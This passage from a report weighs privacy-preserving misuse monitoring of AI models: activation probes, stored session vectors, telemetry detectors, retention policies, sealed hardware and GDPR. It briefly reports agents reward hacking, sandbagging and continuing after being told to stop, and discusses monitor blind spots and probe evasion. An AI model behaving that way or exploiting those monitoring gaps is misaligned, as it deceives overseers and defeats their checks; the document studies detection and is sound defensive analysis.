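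### Misbehaving agents

Monitors that read text also work well on agents. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) covers reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by cheating, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability. The best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Reading the agent's reasoning helped a lot with sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the agent's output, such as its code.

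Activations may therefore add most when the misbehaviour leaves little trace in the text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it while the model is running. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues that the benefit is small when someone can check the output for the hack. Both may be right, because a probe can use much less compute than a model that reads all the text, even if it finds nothing that model would miss.

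Google has put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks and found that pairing probes with a model that reads the text gave the best accuracy at low cost. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that passing uncertain cases to a text-reading model usually improved results. A provider that deletes the text can do this only during the session, not when a suspicion arises a week later.

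### Choosing features before knowing the question

A provider that stores only some features has to decide which ones to keep. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, tested how much this choice matters. They kept 150 of 16,384 SAE features at each of ten layers of Gemma 3, a family of small open models from Google. Using 10,000 conversations written by another model, they trained small networks to label every token with one of seven business topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare.

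One selection rule kept the features with the highest total activation. Another used the topic labels to keep the features whose average activation differed most between topics. The table shows the results for one type of network on Gemma 3 4B. The first column of figures is the F1 score averaged over topics, and the second is the share of tokens in Gemma's answers that the network assigned to a topic the user had asked about.

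| Input | F1 on prepared text | Tokens given a requested topic |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the highest total activation | 87.4 | 69.4% |
| Features chosen using topic labels | 96.4 | 95.3% |
| Raw activations | 96.3 | 95.3% |

A monitor may need features that are not among the strongest overall. Using labels to choose the features solves this, but only for questions the provider already has in mind. On the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the two selection rules scored 94.5 and 96.4, so a provider testing on that model would have seen little of the problem.

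The SAE's main benefit was a smaller monitor, with 2.1 million parameters instead of 20.7 million for the network in the table. It didn't make the monitor more accurate than raw activations did.

These networks read the tokens in order and can detect a change of topic halfway through an answer, which a pooled vector would not show. They had no label for "none of these", and when Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk, the networks mostly labelled them as general news. A session monitor with fixed categories could similarly mislabel a new kind of customer.

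### An experiment that kept only telemetry

Two online articles, Data Party THU's *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?* and DeepHub IMBA's *Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?*, summarise an experiment that stored neither text nor activations. The system reads each message once, computes numbers from it and deletes the text. Eleven of its 28 features, such as the number of tokens used and how often the user retries, don't depend on the wording. The other 17 do, including a count of attempts to override the model's instructions. Llama 3.1 8B generated the test conversations, which covered five types of attack and three types of ordinary use.

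The detector's F1 score was 0.982 with all 28 features and 0.968 with only the 11 that ignore wording. Data Party THU quotes the conclusion that a system which never stores dialogue can detect roughly 98.5 per cent of attacks. But 98.5 per cent is approximately the ratio of the two F1 scores, and F1 combines the share of attacks caught, $R$, with the share of alarms that are correct, $P$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

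A score of 0.968 could mean that the detector caught 94 per cent of attacks with no false alarms, or that it caught all of them but about 6 per cent of its alarms were false. The ratio of two such scores doesn't show how many attacks the detector caught.

The comparison also doesn't show what a provider loses by deleting text, because both versions delete it. Only one uses the wording before deletion, and neither summary reports a detector with access to stored conversations. The summaries also describe the configurations differently. According to Data Party THU, R8 is the version with 11 features, while DeepHub IMBA describes it as an improved detector tested on 27 features.

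Some of the attacks were also easy to find by counting. One type repeatedly retried requests after refusals, and another filled up the model's context, so features that count retries and tokens measure almost exactly what defines these attacks. The shipping company's three requests would be of ordinary length and need no retries.

At first the system caught only about 75 per cent of jailbreaks, because it averaged the jailbreak score over all turns and the attack appeared late in the conversation. Using the highest score from any turn instead raised that share.

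### False alarms with no text to check

In the telemetry experiment, attacks made up five of the eight scenarios. In real traffic, serious misuse is much rarer. Suppose one session in 100,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest. Then 100,000 sessions produce on average

$$1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \text{ true alarms} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 99{,}999 \times 0.001 \approx 100 \text{ false ones}$$

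which is about 111 false alarms for each true one. With the 43 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms of McKenzie and colleagues' probe, there would be over 2,300.

A provider with 10 million sessions a day would have about 10,000 false alarms a day. If it had kept the text, reviewers or another model could dismiss most of them quickly. With only vectors, a reviewer can look at the active features or run more probes, but both checks tend to repeat the first probe's mistake because they use the same vector.

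Combining results across an account's sessions can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each account has 30 sessions, one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and three of each attacker's sessions are bad, which keeps bad sessions at one in 100,000. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least three alarms, it catches about 73 per cent of attackers. If false alarms are independent, it also investigates about four in every million innocent accounts, or one innocent customer for roughly every 18 attackers.

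However, false alarms are not independent, since a company that tests its clients' security may trigger the same probe every day. If one account in 1,000 is like this, the provider will flag about 14 innocent accounts for each attacker. This kind of counting also requires only one stored flag per session, not a vector. Vectors are more useful when no single session triggers an alarm, as with the shipping company, but that is also when a reviewer would most want to read the text.

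### What a reviewer can no longer see

A max-pooled vector mostly hides the order of events within a session. In OpenAI's example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop, the vector might show an instruction to stop and a series of actions, but not which came first.

The order of turns can matter a lot for detection. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) studied attacks that first build trust, then change direction and escalate. Each change moves the model's activation, so its total path is much longer than in a harmless conversation. Five numbers describing this path raised detection from 76.2 to 93.8 per cent on synthetic conversations. A provider could compute and store such numbers before deleting the activations, but only for patterns it already knows about.

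The stored vector also loses exact commands. A command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a company's backups may differ only in the folder's name. Investigators would also want the addresses of attacked machines and the names of stolen files to warn the victims. If a victim has found the attacker's script on its own server, the provider can encode the script and look for sessions that seem to contain it. This investigative use of guess confirmation requires someone else to have kept the text.

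Without quotations from the session, a provider would find it hard to justify suspending a customer or reporting one to the police, because a probe score of 0.97 doesn't show what the customer is supposed to have done. Data Party THU acknowledges that the telemetry system doesn't provide detailed explanations or allow individual cases to be examined.

Some false alarms would be obvious to anyone who could read the text. McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave a high score to text about someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, because of the word "emergency". It also missed dangerous requests phrased as jokes or in ethical language, such as a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". Adding a harmless task could also lower the score, as when a request for a Barcelona itinerary ended by asking how to harass people on the streets.

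A provider may also fail to notice that a probe measures the wrong thing. *Probing is not enough* audited a probe meant to detect whether a model was aware of being monitored. Removing a single tag from the prompts lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, the level of guessing. The audit required editing the prompts and running them again, which a provider can't do with only the stored vectors.

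Tests on familiar data can miss such faults. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that their classifier of malicious prompts looked good enough to buy in standard tests, but not when they tested it on a dataset they had left out of its training. A provider that deletes customers' text would have to run these audits on invented sessions or on sessions from people who have agreed to share them.

### Running a new probe on old vectors

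Suppose that in November security researchers publish a new way of disabling backups, and a provider wants to know whether anyone used its model for this in October. The provider writes a few hundred example sessions, encodes them the same way as the October sessions, trains a new probe on them, and runs it on every vector from October. Ten million vectors at 8 KB each take up 80 GB, which one server can process in minutes or hours.

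This kind of re-scoring partly solves a problem that McKenzie and colleagues describe, which is that someone has to choose in advance what to monitor and may overlook something important. It can still fail if the encoder did not capture the relevant details or the provider dropped the features that represent them.

Another difficulty is that a provider that deletes its customers' text has no real examples to label for training. McKenzie and colleagues got much better results after adding real examples from the setting where they tested the probe. A blog post about their study, *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, says that 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 and 256 raised it above 0.97. Goodfire succeeded at Rakuten with probes trained on invented messages, but Tillman and Mossing's results on unfamiliar text suggest that this approach won't always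 work.

The same procedure can detect topics unrelated to misuse. A new owner could train a probe to find sessions about union organising, and a government could ask for one that finds people seeking an abortion. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for sensitive attributes, such as users' vulnerabilities, could make manipulation or surveillance easier. The customer may have agreed only to monitoring for cyberattacks, but nothing in the vector prevents other uses, and the customer cannot see when someone runs another probe.

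If the provider had stored only 20 misuse scores, it would be much less able to detect new kinds of misuse or infer private facts about users. Someone could still combine the scores in new ways, and a high score for self-harm would reveal something about a person's health. But the scores would be of little use for inferring union membership, and probably also for detecting the new attack on backups.

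People who try to evade a probe sometimes succeed, so McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

### When the model or the encoder changes

Providers often replace their models. A new model represents concepts along different directions, so its activations need a new SAE, and feature 17 of the new SAE is unrelated to feature 17 of the old one. Retraining the SAE on an unchanged model can also change what each numbered feature represents. The provider can't re-encode old sessions because it has deleted their text.

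The old vectors remain usable if the provider keeps the old encoder and its probes. After an update in November, for example, it could still re-score October's sessions with a new probe, trained on new examples encoded with the old encoder. It can't directly compare an October vector with a November one, so an attacker whose sessions span the update would be harder to follow. But it can compare probe scores if it has adjusted both probes to have the same false-alarm rate.

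One solution is to run both encoders for a full retention period after an update. If the provider keeps vectors for 30 days, it can store both an old and a new vector for every session during the 30 days after the update. The old vectors cover the whole retention period until those 30 days end, and the new ones cover it afterwards. When the activations come from the main model, this means running the old model on every session for another month, which could be very expensive.

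A small sidecar model that stays the same when the main model changes would avoid most of these updates. But it may represent complicated sessions less well and might miss signals that exist only inside the main model, such as the one Goodfire found during reward hacking.

The provider could also encode a large set of public texts with both encoders and train a network to translate old vectors into new ones. This is easier than vec2vec's translation, because the provider has both vectors for each text. Details that the old encoder discarded would still be missing, and small translation errors could matter when the monitor must detect one session in 100,000.

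Even a minor model update calls for new tests, because a feature selection method that works well on one model may work badly on a closely related one, as happened with Gemma 3. The monitor could then miss attacks without any visible error.

### Testing detection and inversion on the same vectors

Researchers would have to measure detection and inversion on the same stored vectors to judge the whole scheme. Tillman and Mossing, McKenzie and colleagues, and Mallagundla and Patel measured only detection. Vec2Text's recovery rates come from attacks on other models' embeddings, so a provider that combined them with these detection results might report the detection rate of one encoder and the privacy of another.

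Two studies described earlier come close to testing detection and privacy together. Hoefler and colleagues measured both classification accuracy and reconstruction for sparse activations, but only on images. Kurilenko measured search quality and tested attacks on the same text embeddings, but searching for similar documents is a different task from finding misuse.

A suitable experiment would encode a set of long sessions, some containing known misuse, with several versions of the encoder. For each version, it would measure how much misuse a monitor catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent or lower, and how often an attacker recovers the text, confirms a name or links two accounts. It should include very small records, such as the ten features that worked for detecting harassment, as well as full session vectors.

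## Storing vectors compared with other ways of avoiding text logs

A provider can avoid holding its customers' text in other ways besides storing session vectors. The customer can store the text and let the provider's software read it there. The provider can also process the text inside sealed hardware that its staff can't look into, or keep only summaries or scores. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to have customers hold the text, after publicly disagreeing about whether a provider had to keep records of how its strongest models were used. Neither company mentioned activation vectors when it announced its system.

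### The dispute over 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models, for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule applied on every platform that sold these models and overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep using Anthropic's other models on the old terms.

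Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. It later added that some attackers use credentials stolen from a legitimate business, which a provider can hardly notice without a record of how that business normally behaves. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If the automated systems flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it longer.

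Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, for reasons Anthropic itself lists. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and change contracts. Some firms also work under rules that don't allow outside reviewers to see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It expected to lose business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule.

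On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the text stays under the customer's control. OpenAI agreed that checking each interaction separately was no longer enough, but said that software could do the wider check without its staff seeing the content.

The Next Web wrote that nobody outside OpenAI could verify this claim until the company published the technical white paper it had promised for September. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), but the white paper does not seem to have appeared by late November. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had also said little about how the system would handle false positives.

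Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under EFS, customers keep the text in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software analyses it there. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". The Stack was more cautious, noting that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. EFS reached public beta in late November.

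Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. This is hard to reconcile with its statement, two or three weeks earlier, that retention was essential. For these customers, Anthropic went without the cross-session check for up to several months. But it chose who was eligible, and a large bank is less likely to be an attacker than the holder of a new account.

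### Where the text goes and who sees an alert

The two new systems differ less in where they keep the text than in who learns about an alert.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud if the customer buys the model there | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing an option to store it encrypted | In the customer's cloud account |
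| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What reads the text | Automated classifiers, and approved staff after a flag | Automated systems | Automated systems, which Amazon or Google runs on some of their platforms |
| What an alert contains | Staff can open the flagged text | OpenAI gets the category and severity; the customer gets the full alert | The customer gets a "Safety Case" without prompts or responses |
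| Who acts on it | Anthropic | OpenAI decides on enforcement; the customer investigates and can appeal | The customer's security team |
| Exceptions | Anthropic keeps flagged text for longer | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review | Each protection is optional |

Help Net Security reports that a Safety Case under EFS goes to the customer's security team, which can load it into its existing software for security alerts. This works well when the customer is the victim. If an intruder has stolen an employee's credentials, or an agent has broken into an internal database, the customer wants to know and has the authority to stop it.

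Alerting the customer works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the alert goes to the people who planned the attack. OpenAI's design covers this case because OpenAI also receives a signal and can suspend the account. Anthropic's announcement describes neither such a signal nor what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored its alerts. Anthropic may have an unpublished answer, or it may rely on offering EFS only to organisations it considers trustworthy.

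OpenAI's signal reveals at most 6 bits per check if each check has 64 possible outcomes (combinations of category and severity, plus "no alert"). The list of active features in the earlier example reveals up to 12,900 bits. By the limit described earlier for short records, 6 bits can multiply someone's chance of guessing a text by at most 64.

But the software can run more than one check on the same text. A hundred different checks could reveal up to 600 bits, and if the provider can change the software at any time, it can keep adding new ones. Repeated checks can reveal more from customer-held text than from a session vector, because the text contains every detail. The customer does have more control over this text than over vectors on the provider's servers, since it can cut off access and its audit log can show when the software read the files. However, an ordinary access log would not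 show what the software checked for.

#### Attackers who use several customers' accounts

Suppose an attacker has stolen credentials from five companies and runs part of an operation through each. Under either system, each company's storage holds about a fifth of the evidence. Software that reads one company's files at a time will miss the pattern unless it carries some information from one company to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither has publicly explained how this would work when the accounts belong to different customers.

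Anything the software carries over would have to be text, a score or something in between, such as a session vector. Session vectors might therefore be useful inside these systems rather than as a replacement for them.

#### A record that zero retention would not create

Under a traditional zero-retention agreement, a customer that deletes its own copy of a session can expect no copy to remain. Under EFS, the provider doesn't hold the text, but the customer has to keep a copy. A hospital that wanted no record of certain questions would have to protect an archive of them, and pay to store the data and move it in and out of storage.

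When each customer's text is kept in that customer's own storage, someone who breaks into one archive gets only that customer's text, whereas a breach of a central log would expose everyone's. However, the monitoring software needs permission to read every customer's files. If the provider manages these permissions in one place, an intruder there might be able to open many archives, so how the provider releases keys to its software matters as much as where the files are stored.

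### Processing text inside sealed hardware

Customer-held keys can't keep the text encrypted all the time. The model needs the unencrypted text to respond, and the monitor needs it to check for misuse. While either is processing the text, whoever runs the computer can normally read it from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In outline, it works as follows.

1. The processor sets up an isolated area, encrypts the memory that the area uses and blocks the computer's operator from reading it.
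2. The processor computes a hash of the program running in the area and signs it with a key built into the chip. This is called attestation.
3. The customer's software checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hash belongs to the program it expects.
4. If both checks succeed, the customer's software encrypts the text so that only the isolated area can decrypt it.

OpenAI began testing a service of this kind, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the companion of Private Safety Processing, which would check for misuse. As with the earlier preview, few details are public. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the service, who was testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost.

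*private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run systems on sealed hardware. It describes the privacy benefits as real but weaker than those of end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Users of sealed hardware still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the system that monitors for abuse, among others.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He leads the OpenAI team that works on this infrastructure. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

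Updates show why this is difficult for a monitor. Any change to the program changes its hash, so the customer has to decide whether to trust the new version. When a new attack appears, the provider may want to update its monitor within hours, and inspecting each version will delay the update. If the customer instead accepts every version automatically, it learns only that the provider's latest release is running, and that release could copy the text to the provider.

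#### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptographers have also developed ways to compute on data without decrypting it, which would remove the need to trust the hardware. Their overhead has so far made them impractical for large language models, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a confidential system for serving models on widely available hardware.

Stored vectors could be an exception because a linear probe is only a weighted sum, which is one of the easiest calculations to do on encrypted numbers. A provider could run a probe over encrypted session vectors with a reasonable amount of computation. But the resulting score would be encrypted too. If only the customer had the key, the provider would have to rely on the customer to report the score honestly, which an attacker would not do.

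#### Proving that the text is gone

Sealed hardware could also remove the need for customers to trust the provider to delete the text and activations behind a session vector. If the model and the encoder both ran in a sealed area, customers could use attestation to check that the program releases only the answer and the vector. The provider couldn't keep an extra copy of the text without changing the program, and a customer who checked the hash would notice the change. Sealed hardware doesn't make the vector harder to invert once it has left the sealed area.

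### Keeping summaries or scores

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having analysts read their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, and the system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. Claude then writes a description of each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system discards groups that are too small, so that nobody can pick out one person. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam from similar prompts. From 2025, it also used Clio for public reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude.

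Clio is good at finding things that many accounts do in the same way, but it would probably miss the attack on the shipping company. The three requests would end up in three large groups, about software flaws, network inventories and backup settings, together with those of thousands of ordinary administrators. Discarding small groups protects people with unusual interests, but it can also remove serious attackers, because they are rare too. Anthropic already had Clio when it introduced the 30-day rule, so it apparently did not consider summaries of groups enough to catch attacks.

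Providers also keep safety scores, sometimes for much longer than the text. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement of Private Safety Processing how long it will keep the signals it receives.

A score reveals little by itself, but if it is kept for seven years, it can still count against a user after the text needed to check it is gone. Suppose a penetration tester triggers a "cyberattack" score in 2026 while doing authorised work for a client. If the provider looks at the score in 2031, it can no longer read the conversation, and she may no longer have a copy either. The score would be easier to interpret if the provider also stored the classifier's version and false-alarm rate.

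### What two million bait prompts showed

All of these comparisons assume that the text goes only where the provider says it does. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested this between July and November 2026. His team sent AI services nearly two million prompts, each containing bait such as a web address or a login key that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. Each piece of bait appeared in only one prompt, so if someone used it, the team knew which prompt that person had seen and which route it had taken.

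Many of these prompts went through routers instead of straight to the company that made the model. Routers forward requests to whichever hosting company or reseller offers a model at a good price. The team traced about 2,000 such routes, according to *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026). One router passed requests to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed. McDaniel works for a company that sells software for keeping secrets out of prompts, but other accounts of the study agree on the main findings.

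At least three hosting companies showed signs of a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that intruders took a couple of hundred bait keys to Amazon cloud accounts, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The intruders almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since the companies were processing those alongside the bait.

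Zero-retention settings didn't reliably prevent access. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened web addresses from about two thirds of the requests to its models labeled zero-retention or "no data collection". If an address was opened immediately, software may simply have followed the link while processing the prompt. But according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, someone in China opened one address 24 days after the research team sent it, so somebody must have kept it.

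OpenRouter, a large router, dropped three hosting companies after the study. It also stopped listing 125 connections as suitable for zero retention, some only as a precaution, until they pass a check, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

The study doesn't show that every provider leaks, or that the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic would fail this way. Moore recommends going directly to a major provider if a company can't run the model on its own hardware. The study also doesn't show how often thieves steal stored logs. A hosting company had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the intruders were copying text as it entered the system.

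Replacing a provider's logs with session vectors doesn't protect against an intruder who takes the text before it reaches the encoder. Customer-held logs don't either. Sealed hardware could, if the customer encrypts the prompt for the isolated area before sending it, because routers and resellers along the way would then handle only encrypted text.

A stored text log adds proportionally more to such a theft when the intruder stays only briefly. An intruder who copies live traffic for one day and also steals a 30-day log gets 31 days of text instead of one. For an intruder who copies traffic for four months, the log adds only a quarter to the roughly 120 days of text already copied. If the provider stored vectors instead, both intruders would still get the live text. They could use the 30 days of vectors to infer topics, but could probably recover little of the wording of long sessions.

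### Comparing the options

The table assumes each system works as intended. "Sealed processing" means the provider stores encrypted text that only an attested program can read.

| | Harm if someone steals the stored records | What the provider or a court can obtain | Detection across sessions | Appeal | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text logs at the provider | Very high, all customers at once | All the text | Best | Both sides can read the text | Who opened the text, and whether the alert was right |
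| Customer-held logs | High, but normally one customer at a time | The provider has only signals; a court can order the customer to produce the text | Good within one customer, unclear across customers | The customer can read the text and choose what to share | Access to the files, but not easily what the software looked for |
| Sealed processing | Low while the keys and hardware stay secure | Only what the attested program releases, unless someone changes the program | Potentially as good as text logs | Hard unless the program can release the text to the customer | Which program ran, but not whether its judgement was right |
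| Session vectors | Topics, confirmed guesses and sometimes short texts | The same, plus any new probe they run | Untested; new questions are possible later | Hard without the text | The probe and its score, but not what the session said |
| Bare scores | Low, apart from the stigma of a flag | The scores | Good for repeated alerts, poor for patterns that no score covers | Hard without the text | How accurate the classifier is on other texts |

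In a copyright case between the New York Times and OpenAI, a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million of its users' chats. If the chats had been in customers' own storage, OpenAI could have produced only the signals it had received. The other side would have needed separate orders against the customers, which is much more work when there are many of them. But a customer that is itself being sued gains no protection from this arrangement, and its opponent can request the archive that the monitoring system requires.

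#### Making an appeal possible without a central log

Customer-held logs have the clearest advantage when a customer appeals, because the evidence still exists and the customer decides who sees it. However, the provider has to know that the customer hasn't edited the text, which it can check with an ordinary cryptographic hash. During the session, the customer's software generates a long random number. The provider hashes the session's text together with this number and stores only the hash, while the customer stores the text and the number. If the customer later discloses both, the provider can recompute the hash and see whether it matches. A thief who steals the hash can't use it to test guesses about the text without the random number.

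A stored session vector could do part of the same job, because the provider could encode the text that the customer discloses and check that it produces the stored vector. This is a form of guess confirmation that helps the customer. The check is less strict than a hash comparison, since an edit that doesn't affect the vector would pass.

A provider could also combine the two kinds of record by keeping short-lived session vectors and searching them across all its customers, while each customer kept its own text. When several vectors matched a known attack, the provider would ask the affected customers to check their text for those sessions. These checks would rule out most false alarms, and the search across customers could help detect the operation that used five companies' accounts. However, the provider could still search the vectors for other purposes, and customers would still have to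 keep an archive. If a customer refused to check a serious alert, the provider would have to decide from the vectors alone.

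## Whether a stored vector is personal data in law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who stores personal data has duties towards the people the data is about, but the regulation doesn't apply to anonymous data. A session vector stored with one person's account number is almost certainly personal data for the provider, even if nobody can recover any of the session's text from it. Without the account number, the vector's status is less certain and can differ between the provider and a company that receives the vector.

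### How the GDPR defines personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A stored vector is therefore personal data if it relates to a person and someone can identify that person. Neither condition depends on whether anyone can reconstruct the original text.

The article lists identification numbers and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone, so an account number that belongs to one person is enough to identify that person. A number shared by a company's 5,000 employees doesn't identify any one of them, and the company it does identify is not a natural person. But a provider may also record which employee started each session, and some business accounts have only one user.

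The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The vector of a clinic's appointment letter relates to the patient through its content, even if the patient never used the model. A vector that the provider keeps so it can suspend people who misuse the model relates to the user through its purpose, even if the session was about file-transfer software. Under the draft, data that someone clearly uses to evaluate a specific individual is an obvious case of personal data and needs no further tests.

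Article 4(5) covers pseudonymised data, which nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information that the holder keeps separately and protects. If the provider replaces each account number with a random code and keeps the list of codes on another server, it can still look up the customer, so the vectors remain personal data for the provider. Hashing the account number has much the same effect. *Personal data anonymization and pseudonymization in the EU* (2015), from the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, notes that an EU opinion of 2014 classed hash functions as pseudonymisation.

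Recital 26, part of the GDPR's introductory text, sets the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test covers all the means that the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. EU courts have added that a means doesn't count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or is illegal.

The draft applies this test cautiously. It may take into account the means available to rogue employees, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. A law against hacking counts for little if there is evidence that criminals have broken it in comparable situations, and the intrusions that Moore's team found at hosting companies could be such evidence. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify anyone. It advises holders to repeat the assessment periodically because methods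 improve. A vector that was anonymous in 2026 could become personal data in 2029 if someone publishes a better inversion attack.

### Three tests for anonymity

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, set out three tests in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). Singling out means isolating one person's record, with or without learning their name. Linkability means being able to connect two records about the same person, and inference means being able to deduce facts about a person from the data. The table applies the tests to one session vector.

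| Test | Stored with a person's account number | Stored without it |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Fails, because the number picks out the account holder | The vector is almost certainly unique, but may not show whose it is |
| Linkability | Fails, because all the account's sessions have the same number | Probably fails for people with distinctive interests or habits, though nobody has measured how often |
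| Inference | Fails if the features reveal facts about the account holder | Fails if someone can connect the vector to a person |

With the account number, even an uncertain inference can cause a failure. In the earlier example, an active cancer feature meant a 31 per cent chance that the session concerned cancer treatment. The draft requires only a result reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, and an insurer might do so at 31 per cent.

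Removing the account number is not enough if the provider keeps the exact time of each session, because it may be able to tell from its server logs who was connected then. The provider would also have to remove or blur the time, and the monitor could then no longer link a user's sessions from different days.

The 2026 draft keeps the three tests but makes them more precise. Its test for singling out is whether the data contains a unique combination of values that relates to one individual. A vector with 2,000 active features out of 65,536 will nearly always be unique. Twenty yes-or-no flags allow only about a million combinations, so many of 10 million daily sessions must have the same combination as another, and most harmless sessions would have no flags set. A session with a rare set of flags could still be unique.

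Under the draft, a vector that fails a test is not necessarily personal data, because the assessor must still check whether the failure lets anyone identify a person. The vector of a session about sorting algorithms may be unique without revealing who the user was. But if the user began by pasting in their CV, a colleague who has the CV and the encoder might recognise the vector.

For inference, the draft suggests comparing the data with a version made without the person's records. If someone can draw the same conclusion from both, it comes from general knowledge and not from the person's data. A session vector does badly on this test because it would not exist without the session. Clio's descriptions of large groups should do better, because leaving out one conversation barely changes them. The test resembles the idea behind differential privacy, so adding strong noise to a vector would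 help it pass, but would leave the monitor with almost nothing to detect.

An attack counts as successful under the draft even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. The holder must then treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the anonymous records separately. If attackers can reconstruct a few short sessions, the whole database of vectors could therefore fall under the GDPR.

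### The same vector in different hands

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, followed the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments and sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

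The Court's summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), reports that opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, so the EDPS didn't have to analyse the content, purpose or effects of the comments. The Court also found that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymising it may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients depended on whether the SRB itself could identify those people when it collected their comments. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

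At the hearing, the EDPS (2025) argued that the perspective of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, comes first. The Court accepted this for the duty to inform people but not as a general rule. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions that is separate from the GDPR. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the ruling also guides private companies because both laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

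Suppose a provider sends session vectors without account numbers or times to a university laboratory that studies misuse. The provider still has the encoder and the customer records, and the vectors are personal data for the provider as long as it can match them to accounts. They may be anonymous for the laboratory, which has neither the encoder nor the records. The records matter more than the encoder, because a provider without the encoder could still look up whose vector it was.

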